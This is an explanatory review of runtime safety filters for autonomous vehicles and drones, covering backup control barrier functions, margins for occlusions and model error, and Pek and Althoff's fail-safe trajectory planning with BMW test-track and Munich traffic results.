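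Blending changes the plan everywhere, because the exponential never reaches zero. At a margin of 50 m the car brakes at 0.04 m/s², too little to notice. The effect is larger for a drone flying 20 m inside a fence. If the fallback is a 30° banked turn away from the fence, blending the bank angles keeps the drone banked at about 4° the whole way, and the planner has to steer against it. The same effect pushed the simulated wildfire helicopter away from the fire when a filter blended its commands.

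A different formula for λ removes the objection. The boundary argument holds as long as λ equals one whenever H is zero or negative, and varies without jumps or infinitely steep slopes. λ can therefore fall in a straight line from one at H = 0 to zero at H = 20 m, and stay at zero beyond that. The drone 20 m inside the fence would then follow its route exactly, though it would still bend away from a route 15 m inside.

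Whatever formula they use, blending and barrier filters also confine the vehicle to the recoverable set, where it could begin its fallback immediately. In the motorway example, H is negative while the car is beside the lorry, so both methods hold the car behind it, as shielding does. This restriction is also why the barrier filter kept the nominal command least often in the simulations by Kim and colleagues.

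How much smaller the recoverable set is than the viability kernel depends on the backup controller. Chen and colleagues compared the two for a car that has to stay in its lane, computing the kernel on a grid. With a backup controller that steered back to the centre of the lane at a set speed, the recoverable set was clearly smaller. When they made the controller steer more aggressively and slow the car to a stop, the two were almost identical. They found nearly the same agreement for an aircraft that turns away from another at its maximum rate, as long as the other aircraft holds its heading. They note that the method works poorly against an opponent that deliberately tries to cause a collision.

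### Choosing the weight by calculation

Blending can make a vehicle oscillate. Van Wijk and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple vehicle that moves along a line. Its nominal controller always accelerates at full power towards a boundary, and its backup controller always brakes fully. Close to the boundary, λ, the weight on the backup controller, is large, and the backup controller pushes the vehicle back. As the margin grows, λ falls and the nominal controller pushes the vehicle forward again. Because λ depends on the size of the margin and hardly at all on how fast the margin is changing, the blend behaves like a spring with very little damping. In the F-16 flights, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues accepted mild oscillation of this kind to leave the pilot more control.

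A barrier condition limits the rate of change and so supplies the missing damping. Van Wijk and colleagues combine the two methods: they keep the weighted average but choose the smallest λ that satisfies the barrier conditions. Every condition is linear in λ, so condition i has the form

$$a_i + b_i\lambda \ge 0$$

Here a_i is the slack that the nominal command leaves in the condition, negative if the command violates it, and b_i is the slack gained by moving all the way to the backup command. The smallest sufficient weight is then

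$$\lambda^\star = \max\Big\{0,\ \max_{i:\,b_i>0}\Big(-\frac{a_i}{b_i}\Big)\Big\}$$

For the car at 20 m/s with a margin of 10 m, holding speed moves the stopping point forward at 20 m/s, but the rule allows only 10 m/s, so a = −10. Full braking keeps the stopping point still, a gain of b = 20. The weight λ* is therefore 0.5, and the car brakes at 3 m/s², as it does with the quadratic program. When the nominal command satisfies every condition, λ* is zero, so this version also follows the plan exactly, like the quadratic program.

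The formula replaces the quadratic program, which may be a further advantage in aviation, where van Wijk and colleagues warn that certification rules may exclude programs that an onboard computer solves numerically. It also needs fewer equations, because the computer needs only the effects of two particular commands on the simulated path, rather than the effect of every possible change in the state. That takes 3n equations, or 24 for the aircraft instead of 72. Sixteen should be enough, because the backup command moves the vehicle along the path already simulated, and its effect follows from that path without further integration.

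In simulation, van Wijk and colleagues flew the eight-variable aircraft at 200 m/s towards a target far beyond a geofence. All three filters kept it inside the fence. Under ordinary blending, λ jumped between zero and one along the fence and the aircraft rolled back and forth. With the calculated weight, it flew smoothly along the fence, much as it did under the full quadratic program. On the simple vehicle, the calculated weight and the quadratic program gave identical results, but this was a special case. The vehicle has one input, and the two commands were the extremes of its range, so a weighted average of them could produce any permitted command.

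With several inputs, the average is more restrictive than the quadratic program. The aircraft's controller uses the same weight for roll rate and load factor, so it can't take over the roll while leaving the load factor to the pilot, as the quadratic program can. Separate weights for each input would help, but van Wijk and colleagues found no simple formula for them.

### Computing a larger backup set in advance

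When the backup horizon is short, a small backup set restricts the vehicle, because the vehicle must always be able to reach the set within a few seconds. A longer horizon would enlarge the recoverable set but would require more computation at every step.

*Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that runs before the vehicle sets out. It starts from a small backup set and looks for a larger one around it, together with a controller that takes the vehicle from the larger set into the smaller one in a fixed time. The search uses polynomials for the vehicle's model, the controller and the boundary of the set. It turns each safety requirement into a claim that some polynomial is never negative, and proves this by writing the polynomial as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2x + 1 can't be negative because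 it equals (x − 1)².

The larger set must also qualify as a backup set, so Chun and colleagues require that the vehicle never leave it on the way to the smaller set. The new controller steers outside the smaller set and the old one takes over inside it, which keeps the vehicle in the larger set indefinitely.

They tested the result with a barrier filter in two simulations. In the first, a vehicle on a line had to stay behind a boundary. The original backup set came no closer than two units to the boundary, and the horizon was two seconds. The filter began to change the nominal command shortly after the start with the original set, while the larger set let the nominal controller keep control noticeably longer. The second simulation used a quadrotor model with four state variables, and the larger set let the nominal controller keep control only slightly longer.

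The search finds the best answer near its starting point, which may not be the best overall. It also requires polynomial models, so Chun and colleagues replaced the sine of the roll angle with x − 0.166x³, and their proof covers that approximation rather than the exact sine. Computation grows quickly with the number of variables, and Chen and colleagues estimate that sum-of-squares methods are practical up to roughly eight to ten. Chun and colleagues list larger models as future work.

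### Remembering earlier fallbacks

A vehicle can build a larger set while driving instead of computing one beforehand. Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, store previously simulated fallback paths. Around each path, the computer places a chain of balls in the space of all state variables. The backup controller carries every state in one ball into the next, and the last ball lies inside the backup set or inside a ball from an earlier chain. Each ball generally has to be larger than the one before it because neighbouring paths can drift apart, but the balls may shrink where the backup controller pulls the paths together.

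Uzun and Daş prove that the backup controller keeps the system within the union of the balls and the original backup set, and that it brings the system from every ball to the original set. A new fallback therefore only has to reach a stored ball within the horizon. The full manoeuvre to the backup set may take longer than the horizon, as long as each chain connects to the next.

In one simulation, a quadrotor had to descend from 11 m into a slot one metre wide and stop at height zero. Its backup controller flew it back up to hover at 12 m. With a five-second horizon, an ordinary backup barrier filter stopped the drone at 8.64 m, because from any lower it could not return to the hover within five seconds. With a 7.5-second horizon it stopped at 5.04 m, and with ten seconds it reached the goal. When the filter used stored paths, a five-second horizon was enough to reach the goal. The computer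 added new chains after 5, 10 and 15 seconds, which lowered the height at which the drone could safely come to rest to 5.33 m, then 2.36 m, and finally below the goal.

The saving in computing time was small in this example. Simulating five seconds instead of ten saved 1.3 ms per step, but checking up to 6,229 stored balls added as much as 0.5 ms. The drone also had to descend in stages while its computer prepared the next chain. The saving should be larger for a more complex model, where each second of simulation takes longer to compute.

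The stored balls are valid only while the surroundings stay as they were when the computer checked them. If somebody parked a vehicle above the slot, the computer would have to discard every chain that passed through that space, along with any later chains that lead into one of them.

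## Margins for other traffic, unseen space and model error

The checks described so far compare a simulated vehicle with a map. The real vehicle is safe only if the map includes every danger and the simulated path stays close to the real one. Neither condition holds exactly, so engineers reduce the free space in the map by enough to cover the errors. Each margin limits the vehicle's speed or its room to manoeuvre, and with too many of them, no plan passes the checks.

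### Seeing far enough to stop

Agrawal and colleagues call the space that the map shows as safe the *perceived safe set*. Their proof assumes that this set, Ĉ_k(t) in round k, lies inside the true safe set C(t) and never shrinks in a later round:

$$\hat C_k(t) \subseteq C(t), \qquad \hat C_k(t) \subseteq \hat C_{k+1}(t)$$

If nothing in the surroundings moves, the computer can meet both conditions by treating unseen space as blocked, as in the quadrotor flights. This turns the range of the sensors into a speed limit. A car at speed v that takes t_d seconds to react and brakes at a rate a has to stop within the distance D that it can see:

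$$v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le D \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \le -a\,t_d + \sqrt{a^2t_d^2 + 2aD}$$

With a delay of 0.5 s, braking of 6 m/s² and 30 m of view, the maximum speed is −3 + √369, or about 16 m/s (58 km/h).

| View | Delay | Braking | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 16.2 m/s |
| 60 m | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 24.0 m/s |
| 30 m | 1.0 s | 6 m/s² | 13.9 m/s |
| 30 m | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² (wet road) | 13.6 m/s |
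| 30 m, narrow lane, oncoming car must stop too | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 10.7 m/s |

Nobody has to program this limit, because at 17 m/s the car would need 32.5 m to stop (8.5 m to react and 24 m to brake), so every candidate runs past the 30 m and fails.

Suppose a car travelling at 24 m/s can see 60 m ahead, then enters fog that cuts its view to 30 m. It still needs 60 m to stop, so no new candidate trajectory passes verification. The stored trajectory ends within the 60 m that the car saw before the fog, which is still empty if nothing can have moved into it.

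### What a blind spot may hide

On a road, obstacles can come out of unseen space. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) assumes that a blind area hides an obstacle whose position and speed are known only to lie within certain intervals. The planner predicts everywhere this obstacle could reach and keeps its trajectories out of that space. At three intersections where fixed or moving objects blocked the view, the planner prevented every collision and the vehicle still crossed at an acceptable speed.

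Assuming too much danger behind each obstacle can stop the car altogether. Suppose the safety check assumes that a pedestrian could run out at 3 m/s from behind any parked van, 1 m from the car's path. The pedestrian would reach the path in a third of a second, before a car with a delay of 0.5 s began to brake. Only a stationary car would pass the check, so the car could not drive past a parked van without leaving a much wider gap.

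A car can be less cautious about unseen space if it keeps track of what it saw earlier. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) points out that an estimate based only on the current view includes hidden vehicles that the car would already have seen. Its method treats a hidden vehicle as possible only if some past path for it is consistent with all the earlier camera frames, the road map and the limits on how such a vehicle can move.

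Suppose a parked lorry hides 12 m of the next lane, and for three seconds the car's sensors have covered both ends of that stretch and detected nothing entering or leaving. A hidden vehicle 5 m long can have moved at most 7 m in that time. If it accelerates at no more than 3 m/s², it cannot now be going faster than about 6.5 m/s (the square root of 2 × 3 × 7). Without that history, the computer would have to allow for a hidden vehicle travelling at the speed limit.

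### Where other traffic could be

The simplest worst-case assumption for a moving obstacle that the car can see is a limit on its speed. A pedestrian who moves at no more than 2 m/s is within 6 m of the starting point after three seconds. For vehicles, a limit on acceleration gives a much smaller set of possible positions at first, because a car at 20 m/s can't stop or turn round at once.

Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, compute such sets for every road user. They start from all the positions and speeds that the measurements allow, apply every permitted acceleration, and collect all the places the road user could occupy at time t. With O_b(t) for this *occupancy set* of road user b, and O_ego(t) for the places the car itself could occupy given its own tracking errors, the check is

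$$O_{\text{ego}}(t) \cap O_b(t) = \varnothing \quad \text{for all } b \text{ and all } t \in [0, t_h]$$

where t_h is the length of the checked trajectory. Researchers have also used predictions of this kind in a test BMW.

To keep the sets small, Pek and colleagues assume that other vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 8 m/s², do not reverse, stop accelerating at a certain top speed, and change only into lanes that run in the same direction. The table shows how far along its lane a car could travel if it starts at 20 m/s and has a top speed of 30 m/s.

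| Time | Nearest position | Furthest position | Length of the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 16 m | 24 m | 8 m |
| 2 s | 24 m | 54 m | 30 m |
| 3 s | 25 m | 84 m | 59 m |

Measurement errors widen the stretch of road that another vehicle could occupy. An error of 0.5 m in its position and 1 m/s in its speed adds 1.5 m at each end after one second.

To describe legal behaviour, the set must exclude states that make a violation unavoidable, as well as illegal positions. A car 10 cm from a centre line that it must not cross, moving towards it at 1 m/s, is still in a legal position but will cross the line whatever it does. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) removes such states too. In its example, a road with a no-passing sign, this leaves a smaller set than removing only the forbidden lane.

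Assumptions about how other road users move can fail. Pek and colleagues assume that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s², but somebody who goes from standing to an ordinary walk in one second exceeds that. If a road user breaks an assumption, the framework drops it for that road user and computes a larger set of positions they could reach. By then the automated car may have committed to a trajectory that relied on the smaller set. When an oncoming car crosses the centre line, the computer has to withdraw space that it had marked as safe, and the stored fallback may run through that space. The stored trajectory stays safe only while other road users keep to the assumptions, although Pek and colleagues say that it already allowed for everything they might do.

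### When the sets fill the road

If two cars in the next lane are 60 m apart and both doing 20 m/s, then by the table the rear car could travel 54 m in two seconds and the front car only 24 m, which would leave 30 m between them. After three seconds the gap could be down to about 1 m. Any candidate that stays in the gap for three seconds therefore fails, although drivers merge into much smaller gaps every day.

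Pek and colleagues use two planning horizons. The ordinary planner makes a long plan based on what other drivers will probably do. The computer checks only the first part of that plan, followed by a short fallback, against everything those drivers could do. A long plan that would fail this strict check at first often passes a moment later, because new measurements replace the earlier, wider predictions of where other vehicles could be.

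The drawback is that the guarantee ends at t_h. Given unlimited time, another car that is free to drive anywhere could reach any place on the road where the vehicle might stop. A stopping place in traffic can therefore be a backup set only if the designer also assumes that other drivers will not run into a stationary car they can see.

Drones can also be hit by objects that were outside their mapped space when they checked a trajectory. The quadrotor of Agrawal and colleagues checked its trajectories inside a block of mapped space 4 m long, 4 m wide and 2 m high, centred on the drone. An object moving at 1 m/s from outside the block could reach the centre in two seconds from the sides, or one second from above or below, but a candidate trajectory could last four seconds. The researchers suggest maps that identify the type of each obstacle, so that the computer has to allow for movement only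 from objects that can move.

### A tube around the trajectory

Gusts push the vehicle off its simulated path, and its sensors misjudge its position. The undisturbed safety proof ignores both, so Agrawal and colleagues add a stricter check, which relies on the tracking controller's known error bound. If the estimate of the vehicle's state is wrong by at most r at time t_k, and disturbances and sensor noise never exceed w̄, then the distance from the trajectory at a later time t is at most

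$$\beta(r,\,t-t_k) + \gamma(\bar w)$$

The term β is what remains of the initial error, and it fades with time. The term γ is the error that disturbances can keep up for ever. The sum is largest at the start, so the real vehicle always stays inside a tube around the trajectory with radius

$$R = \beta(r,0) + \gamma(\bar w)$$

A candidate trajectory is *robustly valid* if it starts at the estimated state, stays at least R from the edge of the perceived safe set until it reaches the backup set, and ends in a backup set that is at least R + r from the edge of the true safe set. The estimated state must be within r of the true state whenever the computer commits to a new trajectory.

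A finite tube radius R exists only if the controller corrects for the disturbance. The drone that held a constant bank in a 3 m/s wind drifted about 80 m on every lap, so no tube would have been wide enough to contain it. If the autopilot instead varies the bank to keep the circle over one spot, the error stays bounded, and R has to cover gusts and the remaining steady error.

### Safe but stuck

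A margin of R around the backup set is enough for safety. The extra r lets the vehicle leave its fallback again.

Suppose R and r are both 10 cm and the designer leaves out the extra r. A drone commits to a trajectory that ends in a hover with its side 10 cm from a wall. When it arrives, its position estimate settles 3 cm closer to the wall than planned. Any new candidate has to start from this estimate, only 7 cm from the wall, so its 10 cm tube cuts into the wall at the start, even if the candidate leads straight away from the wall. Every check fails, so the drone follows its stored trajectory and hovers until its battery runs low.

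With a margin of R + r, the drone hovers 20 cm from the wall. Once the initial error has faded, the estimate is within 10 cm of the hover point and therefore at least 10 cm from the wall, so a candidate that leads away from the wall passes the check. The error falls below r only if γ(w̄) is smaller than r. If gusts alone can hold the drone 12 cm off its trajectory, a margin based on r = 10 cm does not rule out the deadlock.

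The margins on the real drone were less rigorous than the theory. Agrawal and colleagues measured tracking errors of 5 to 10 cm in test flights and set both R and r to 10 cm. Their formula requires R to be larger than r whenever there is any disturbance, because R has to cover both r and the disturbance. They also calculate the narrowest passable gap as 0.58 m by adding the drone's width, one map cell, R and r once each. Leaving half the drone's width, one map cell and R between its centre and each wall would require 0.65 m. The 0.45 m gap that the drone refused is too narrow by both calculations.

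### When the simulated fallback is wrong

Barrier filters that work from a simulated fallback need an allowance too. van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, put a tube around the simulated path and require the whole tube to stay in the safe set and end in the backup set. If the disturbance changes the state at a rate of at most ξ, and L limits how fast neighbouring paths can drift apart, the tube's radius after τ seconds is

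$$\delta(\tau) = \frac{\xi}{L}\left(e^{L\tau}-1\right)$$

The radius grows exponentially with the backup horizon, so a longer horizon helps only up to a point. The paper's first simulation models a vehicle on a line with an acceleration of at most 1 and a disturbance of at most 0.08, for which L is 1. The radius is 0.05 after half a second and 0.2 after 1.25 seconds. After five seconds it would be 11.8, although the disturbance can shift the state by only about 1.2. Past a certain horizon, the inflated tube no longer fits into the backup set, and the set of states that the filter accepts starts to shrink.

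The bound is much tighter if the backup controller pulls neighbouring paths together at a rate k. The radius is then (ξ/k)(1 − e^{−kτ}), which never exceeds ξ/k. The backup controller had this property in the second simulation, of a spacecraft that must not spin faster than 1 radian per second. Under the disturbance, the ordinary backup filter let the spacecraft exceed the limit several times, while the robust one kept it within the limit throughout.

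The ordinary filter always has a permitted command, but the robust version may not, because its quadratic program can have no solution. When that happens, the backup controller steers until a solution exists again. This is safe as long as the backup controller can hold the vehicle in the backup set under every disturbance up to ξ, which the designer has to prove separately.

### Estimating the disturbance on the way

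Allowing for the worst disturbance at every moment wastes room if the wind is steady, because the vehicle can measure its effect. van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, compare the vehicle's measured motion with the model's prediction and attribute the difference to a disturbance, which they then include in the simulated fallback. The tube only has to cover the error in the estimate, which is at most

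$$\bar e(t) = e^{-\lambda t}\,\delta_d + \frac{\delta_v}{\lambda}\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)$$

where δ_d limits the size of the disturbance, δ_v limits how fast it changes, and λ sets how quickly the estimator reacts.

With δ_d = 0.08, δ_v = 0.016 and λ = 2 per second, the error bound falls from 0.08 to 0.018 within one second and then approaches 0.008. The disturbance may change during the fallback, so the filter adds δ_v for every second of prediction. Once the bound has settled near 0.008, the filter has to allow for about 0.024 one second ahead, instead of 0.08. If the disturbance is constant, the error decays to zero.

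In the simulation of a vehicle moving along a line, the new filter and the worst-case version both kept the vehicle safe, and the new filter allowed higher speeds. The filter that ignored the disturbance failed to keep it safe. In a second simulation, a quadrotor's operator had lost contact, so its nominal command was zero thrust. The new filter kept the quadrotor above its minimum height despite a sideways disturbance of 1 m/s² and a vertical one of up to 0.5 m/s², but this test did not compare it with other filters.

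The method assumes that the vehicle's state is known exactly. A large λ makes the estimate react quickly, but also makes it follow the noise in real sensors. A sudden gust that exceeds δ_v invalidates the bound. For the six-variable quadrotor, the computer must solve 78 equations at each step, compared with 42 for the ordinary backup filter.

### Errors in the vehicle's own position

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested how position error affects a backup filter on a real Segway. They estimated its position with a camera and, after comparing the estimates with motion capture, assumed an error of up to 0.4 m. The Segway drove at 1 m/s towards a line 2 m from its origin. With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed behind the line but the real Segway crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With a filter that tightened every condition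 in proportion to the possible error, both stayed behind it. Setting these margins required limits on how fast certain functions can change. The team found some of these limits by taking the steepest slope among states sampled in a simulator, which may miss the worst case.

Their filter allows for the error in the present state estimate but not for its growth during the fallback. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* accounts for that growth. The backup controller will act on future estimates, which depend on measurements the vehicle has not yet taken, so the computer simulates the fallback as if no more measurements arrived. It surrounds this path with a tube that starts at the present estimation error and grows from there. If the tube stays safe and ends in the backup set, the real vehicle has a safe command available within its input limits. The proof also requires a backup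 set where the estimation error stays bounded, so a drone that navigates by camera should retreat to a place with plenty of visible features.

### Computing the tracking error in advance

Many roboticists plan around obstacles that are a little larger than the real ones. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin, 2017) calculates how much larger they have to be. The method treats tracking as a pursuit game in which an accurate model of the vehicle, disturbed by wind, chases the simple model used by the planner, which evades it. Before the vehicle sets out, a Hamilton–Jacobi computation finds the greatest distance that can ever open up between the two models, called the *tracking error bound*. The computation also produces a table of the best command for each relative position, which the vehicle looks up as it moves.

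A one-dimensional case shows where the bound comes from. Suppose the planner's point moves along a line at up to v and can reverse instantly, while the drone can accelerate at a. The drone should follow v²/a behind the point. If the point suddenly reverses, the drone closes in at 2v, passes the point, and needs a distance of

$$\frac{(2v)^2}{2a} = \frac{2v^2}{a}$$

to match its speed, so it ends up v²/a on the other side. With a = 4 m/s², the bound is 1 m at 2 m/s and 0.25 m at 1 m/s.

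The bound is cautious because an ordinary planner does not try to escape the vehicle following it. Herbert and colleagues reduce the effect of this caution by using a fast planner with a large bound in open space and a slow one with a small bound near obstacles. The drone may still be outside the smaller bound when it begins to switch from fast to slow, so they compute a separate bound for the transition, which is usually slightly larger than the fast planner's.

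In simulation, a quadrotor model with ten state variables followed a three-variable planner and stayed within the bound even when the planner turned abruptly. With a standard feedback controller, it exceeded the bound. A small real quadrotor also stayed within the bound, including when it changed planners. FaSTrack provides padding like the tube radius R, but it does not by itself ensure that a plan ends somewhere safe.

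### Sharing fallback plans

Much of an occupancy set covers movements that the other driver does not intend to make. If vehicles broadcast their committed trajectories, others could avoid only those trajectories and a tube around them. The car in the table, which could be anywhere on a 59 m stretch after three seconds, would then take up its own length plus a metre or so. A committed trajectory suits this better than an ordinary plan because it is safe to follow indefinitely, so a vehicle that loses radio contact can carry out the last one it announced.

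Two vehicles that commit at the same moment could still collide, since each would have checked its new trajectory against the other's old one. They need to take turns, or check again after the messages have had time to arrive. There is little evidence so far. The two quadrotors that Singletary and colleagues flew past each other exchanged their positions and current manoeuvres, but Agrawal and colleagues leave to future work the case of groups of vehicles that may be hostile. Sharing also does not help with pedestrians or with cars that lack the equipment.

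### Learned and statistical bounds

Sets learned from recorded traffic can be much smaller than worst-case sets because they leave out what drivers hardly ever do. *FloCOS* (2026) predicts several sequences of convex shapes for each surrounding vehicle, and the planner has to avoid all of them. If the shapes cover the vehicle's true position at every predicted step and the car stays clear of them, the two cannot collide at those steps. A set that covered the whole road would always be correct but useless, so the evaluation scores coverage, set size and planning results separately.

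The guarantee holds only if the predicted sets cover what the other vehicles do, and a learned predictor achieves this only some of the time. Suppose it covers each vehicle for the whole horizon 95% of the time. With ten vehicles around the car and independent misses, it covers all of them only about 60% of the time. *FloCOS* predicts each vehicle separately, so it does not coordinate its sets when two drivers react to each other. The planner also needs an extra margin between prediction steps, as a barrier filter does between its samples. Pek and colleagues avoid this gap by computing the space a vehicle could occupy over whole time intervals.

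Engineers can measure a predictor's coverage with the formula that Bastani and colleagues use for random simulations. To be 95% confident that the predictor misses in fewer than one case in a thousand, they need 2,995 independent test cases without a miss. The result holds only for traffic like that in the test, not for a city where people drive differently. A car that makes several predictions a second will also soon make thousands, so even this low miss rate could lead to misses.

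## Fallback planning in self-driving cars

Pek and colleagues' method checks a car's planned motion over the next few seconds against everything that other road users may lawfully do. It has come closer to use in a real car than most of the methods so far. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, had already used this kind of check on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. But a check alone can only reject a plan, which leaves the car with nothing to follow. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, therefore pair every plan with an emergency one, and they report tests of the method in a BMW 7-series.

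### Where the emergency plan has to end

A "fail-safe trajectory" is a fallback manoeuvre that must end in an *invariably safe set*. This set is the viability kernel of a safe set that changes with the space other road users could lawfully occupy.

A car can be in the safe set while moving. For example, a car following another at a safe distance is in the set because it can still brake in time whatever the car ahead does. Computing the whole set is too slow, so Pek and Althoff use two formulas that each give part of it.

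The *safe distance* is the gap at which braking is enough. For a car at speed v that brakes at a after a reaction time δ, behind one at speed v_b that can brake at a_b (at least as hard as a), it is

$$\Delta_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\delta - \frac{v_b^2}{2a_b}$$

The *evasive distance* is the gap at which swerving into the next lane is enough. The swerve covers a sideways distance w at a sideways acceleration a_y and takes

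$$t_{\text{eva}} = \sqrt{2w/a_y} + \delta$$

The gap must be at least the distance the car covers in that time, minus the distance the braking car ahead covers.

If both cars are travelling at 14 m/s, the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², the front car brakes at 5 m/s² and the reaction time is 0.3 s, the safe distance for braking is 9.1 m. With lanes 3.5 m apart and a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², the evasive distance for swerving into the next lane is 3.8 m. For a stationary obstacle, the distances are 28.7 m and 17.3 m respectively. If the next lane is free, the car can therefore start to swerve later than it would have to start braking.

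The swerve formula is optimistic because it leaves out the time the car needs to straighten up. After 3.5 m at full sideways acceleration, the car is in the next lane but still moving sideways at 7.5 m/s, so the planner still has to find a complete path. In the swerves that Pek and Althoff show from their tests, the car straightened up and ended where braking alone would keep it safe.

Pek and Althoff start the fallback at the *time-to-react*, the latest moment on the nominal plan at which the car is still in one of the two sets. Like gatekeeper, their method switches as late as it can, but it calculates the switch time from these distances instead of simulating one candidate after another.

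### Finding the manoeuvre in time

Gatekeeper simulates a backup controller that engineers wrote beforehand. Pek and Althoff's method computes a new manoeuvre each time, which allows either braking or swerving but requires an optimiser to finish in a few milliseconds.

They get the speed by splitting the problem. The computer plans the motion along the road, then the motion across it with the speeds already fixed. The first part looks roughly like this, leaving out some comfort terms:

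$$\min \int \big(w_a a^2 + w_j j^2\big)\,dt \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(t) \le s_{\max}(t), \qquad s(t_h) + \Delta_{\text{safe}}\big(v(t_h)\big) \le s_{\max}(t_h)$$

Here s is the position along the road, a the acceleration, j the jerk (the rate at which the acceleration changes), and s_max the nearest point that another road user could occupy. Speed, acceleration and jerk also have limits. The last condition requires the manoeuvre to end in the invariably safe set. This condition contains the square of the speed, v², which the optimiser cannot handle as a constraint, so Pek and Althoff replace the curve with straight segments that lie slightly above it. With segments 5 m/s wide and braking of 4 m/s², the car keeps at most 0.8 m more distance than it needs.

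The computer first checks whether full braking would avoid a collision, since passengers prefer braking to swerving. If it wouldn't, the computer considers a swerve, which requires sharing the tyres' grip between steering and braking. A car 2 s from a collision needs 2.4 m/s² of sideways acceleration to clear a 3.5 m lane, which leaves 7.6 m/s² of a total 8 m/s² for braking. At 1.25 s, it needs 7.8 m/s² sideways, which leaves about 2 m/s² for braking.

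Planning the two directions separately can miss manoeuvres that depend on both at once. When that happens, the car makes less progress but still has the fallback from the previous round. The safety proof uses the same induction as gatekeeper's, with a parked car as the base case.

### Not causing an accident

Pek and Althoff promise that the car will not cause a collision, but not that it will never be in one. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) calls this *legal safety* and defines a plan as safe if it provably avoids collisions however other road users lawfully behave.

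When the computer plans a fallback in the car's own lane, it ignores the vehicles behind, because they have a duty to keep their distance. The guarantee assumes that other road users obey traffic law, so it still holds if the car brakes hard and a tailgating van hits it, or if another driver runs a red light and hits it from the side. A planner that also allowed for every unlawful move would rarely let the car set off.

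In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested the method on critical scenes recorded in real traffic. Pek describes one scene from Munich in which a man walks along the pavement looking at his phone, then steps into the road. Crossing in front of a moving car is unlawful under the specification, so the method would normally have predicted that he would stay on the pavement. The researchers switched that rule off for him before he stepped out, and the car slowed and let him cross. Pek suggests that a separate module could decide when to do this by predicting who is about to break a rule. The man's safety would then depend on that module, which the proof does not cover.

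Leaving a traffic rule out of the prediction doesn't make the car less safe, because the computer then allows for a wider range of behaviour and the car drives more cautiously. Including a rule that people often break makes the car less cautious and can leave it unprepared when someone breaks that rule. Pek and Althoff count it as an advantage that, after a crash, the manufacturer could show that somebody else had broken the law, though this benefits the manufacturer more than the pedestrian.

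### On the test track

In August 2018, the team made 127 test runs in two days on a closed BMW site, at up to 15 m/s and in weather ranging from heavy rain to sunshine. The physical obstacles were foam dummies of a car and a pedestrian. For safety, all moving road users were simulated by the car's computer.

Some runs used a deliberately bad planner that aimed for random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored obstacles. In one run, the car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards the foam car. Seven seconds into the plan, the fallback took over, and the car stopped directly in front of the dummy.

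In another run, a simulated car cut in from the left about 45 m ahead and braked hard. The BMW, travelling at 12.6 m/s, swerved onto the hard shoulder with a sideways acceleration of 4.1 m/s². When the team ruled out the shoulder in a similar run, the car braked in its lane instead. The hardest swerve, at 4.8 m/s², was around a simulated pedestrian whom the team had timed to step out at the last moment the car could still react. In the runs for which Pek and Althoff give times, the check took 13 to 26 ms on a processor slowed to 1.2 GHz.

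The car stayed safe in every run, but Pek reports that it strayed up to 2.25 m from its planned position. The BMW is 2.17 m wide and the lanes were 3.5 m wide, which leaves 0.67 m on each side of a centred car. He doesn't give the direction of the largest error. If it was sideways, the car left its lane, and if it was lengthwise, a stop planned 2 m short of an obstacle would have ended in a collision. The theory allows for a margin around the trajectory, but the tests did not include one.

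Pek describes a first attempt to rebuild each fallback from a library of 16,000 one-second pieces of driving. Each piece has its own controller and a calculated limit on how far the car can drift. A braking manoeuvre fitted well, but for a swerve, the space the car might occupy could extend past the edge of the road.

### In Munich traffic

Checking a plan against every lawful move by other road users could make the car brake constantly. Pek and Althoff ran the check on recordings of four drives in afternoon traffic, on a 17 km route between Munich and Unterschleißheim. A human drove, and the nominal plan was the driver's current steering and pedal input, held constant for six seconds.

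The researchers report the worst of the four drives, which lasted 21 minutes. The computer made 6,157 checks, found a new fallback in 6,056 of them (98.36%) and failed in 101. The researchers examined all 101 failures by hand.

| Why the check failed | Checks | Was the situation unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | yes |
| Sensors too uncertain about the surroundings | 18 | yes |
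| Pedestrian suddenly in the road | 3 | yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | no |
| Optimiser found no solution although one should exist | 14 | no |
| A vehicle drove into a car park that was not on the map | 7 | no |

The checks ran nearly five times a second, so the 101 failures add up to about 21 seconds of a 21-minute drive, and several belong to the same event. All seven failures in the last row came from one car turning into a car park. Once that car was off the map, it could in theory go anywhere, so the area it was predicted to reach soon covered the BMW itself.

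The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car from 13.6 to 8.9 m/s. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not immediately notice. That seems optimistic, since the car would be braking at 2.7 m/s² for no visible reason.

The team worked from recordings, so no intervention changed what happened next, and the drives contain no crash that the method could have prevented. The numbers are a fair measure of how often the check would interrupt an ordinary driver, but they don't measure how often it would save anyone. The 18 failures caused by uncertain sensors count as justified only because the car could not rule out danger, and whether any danger existed is unknown.

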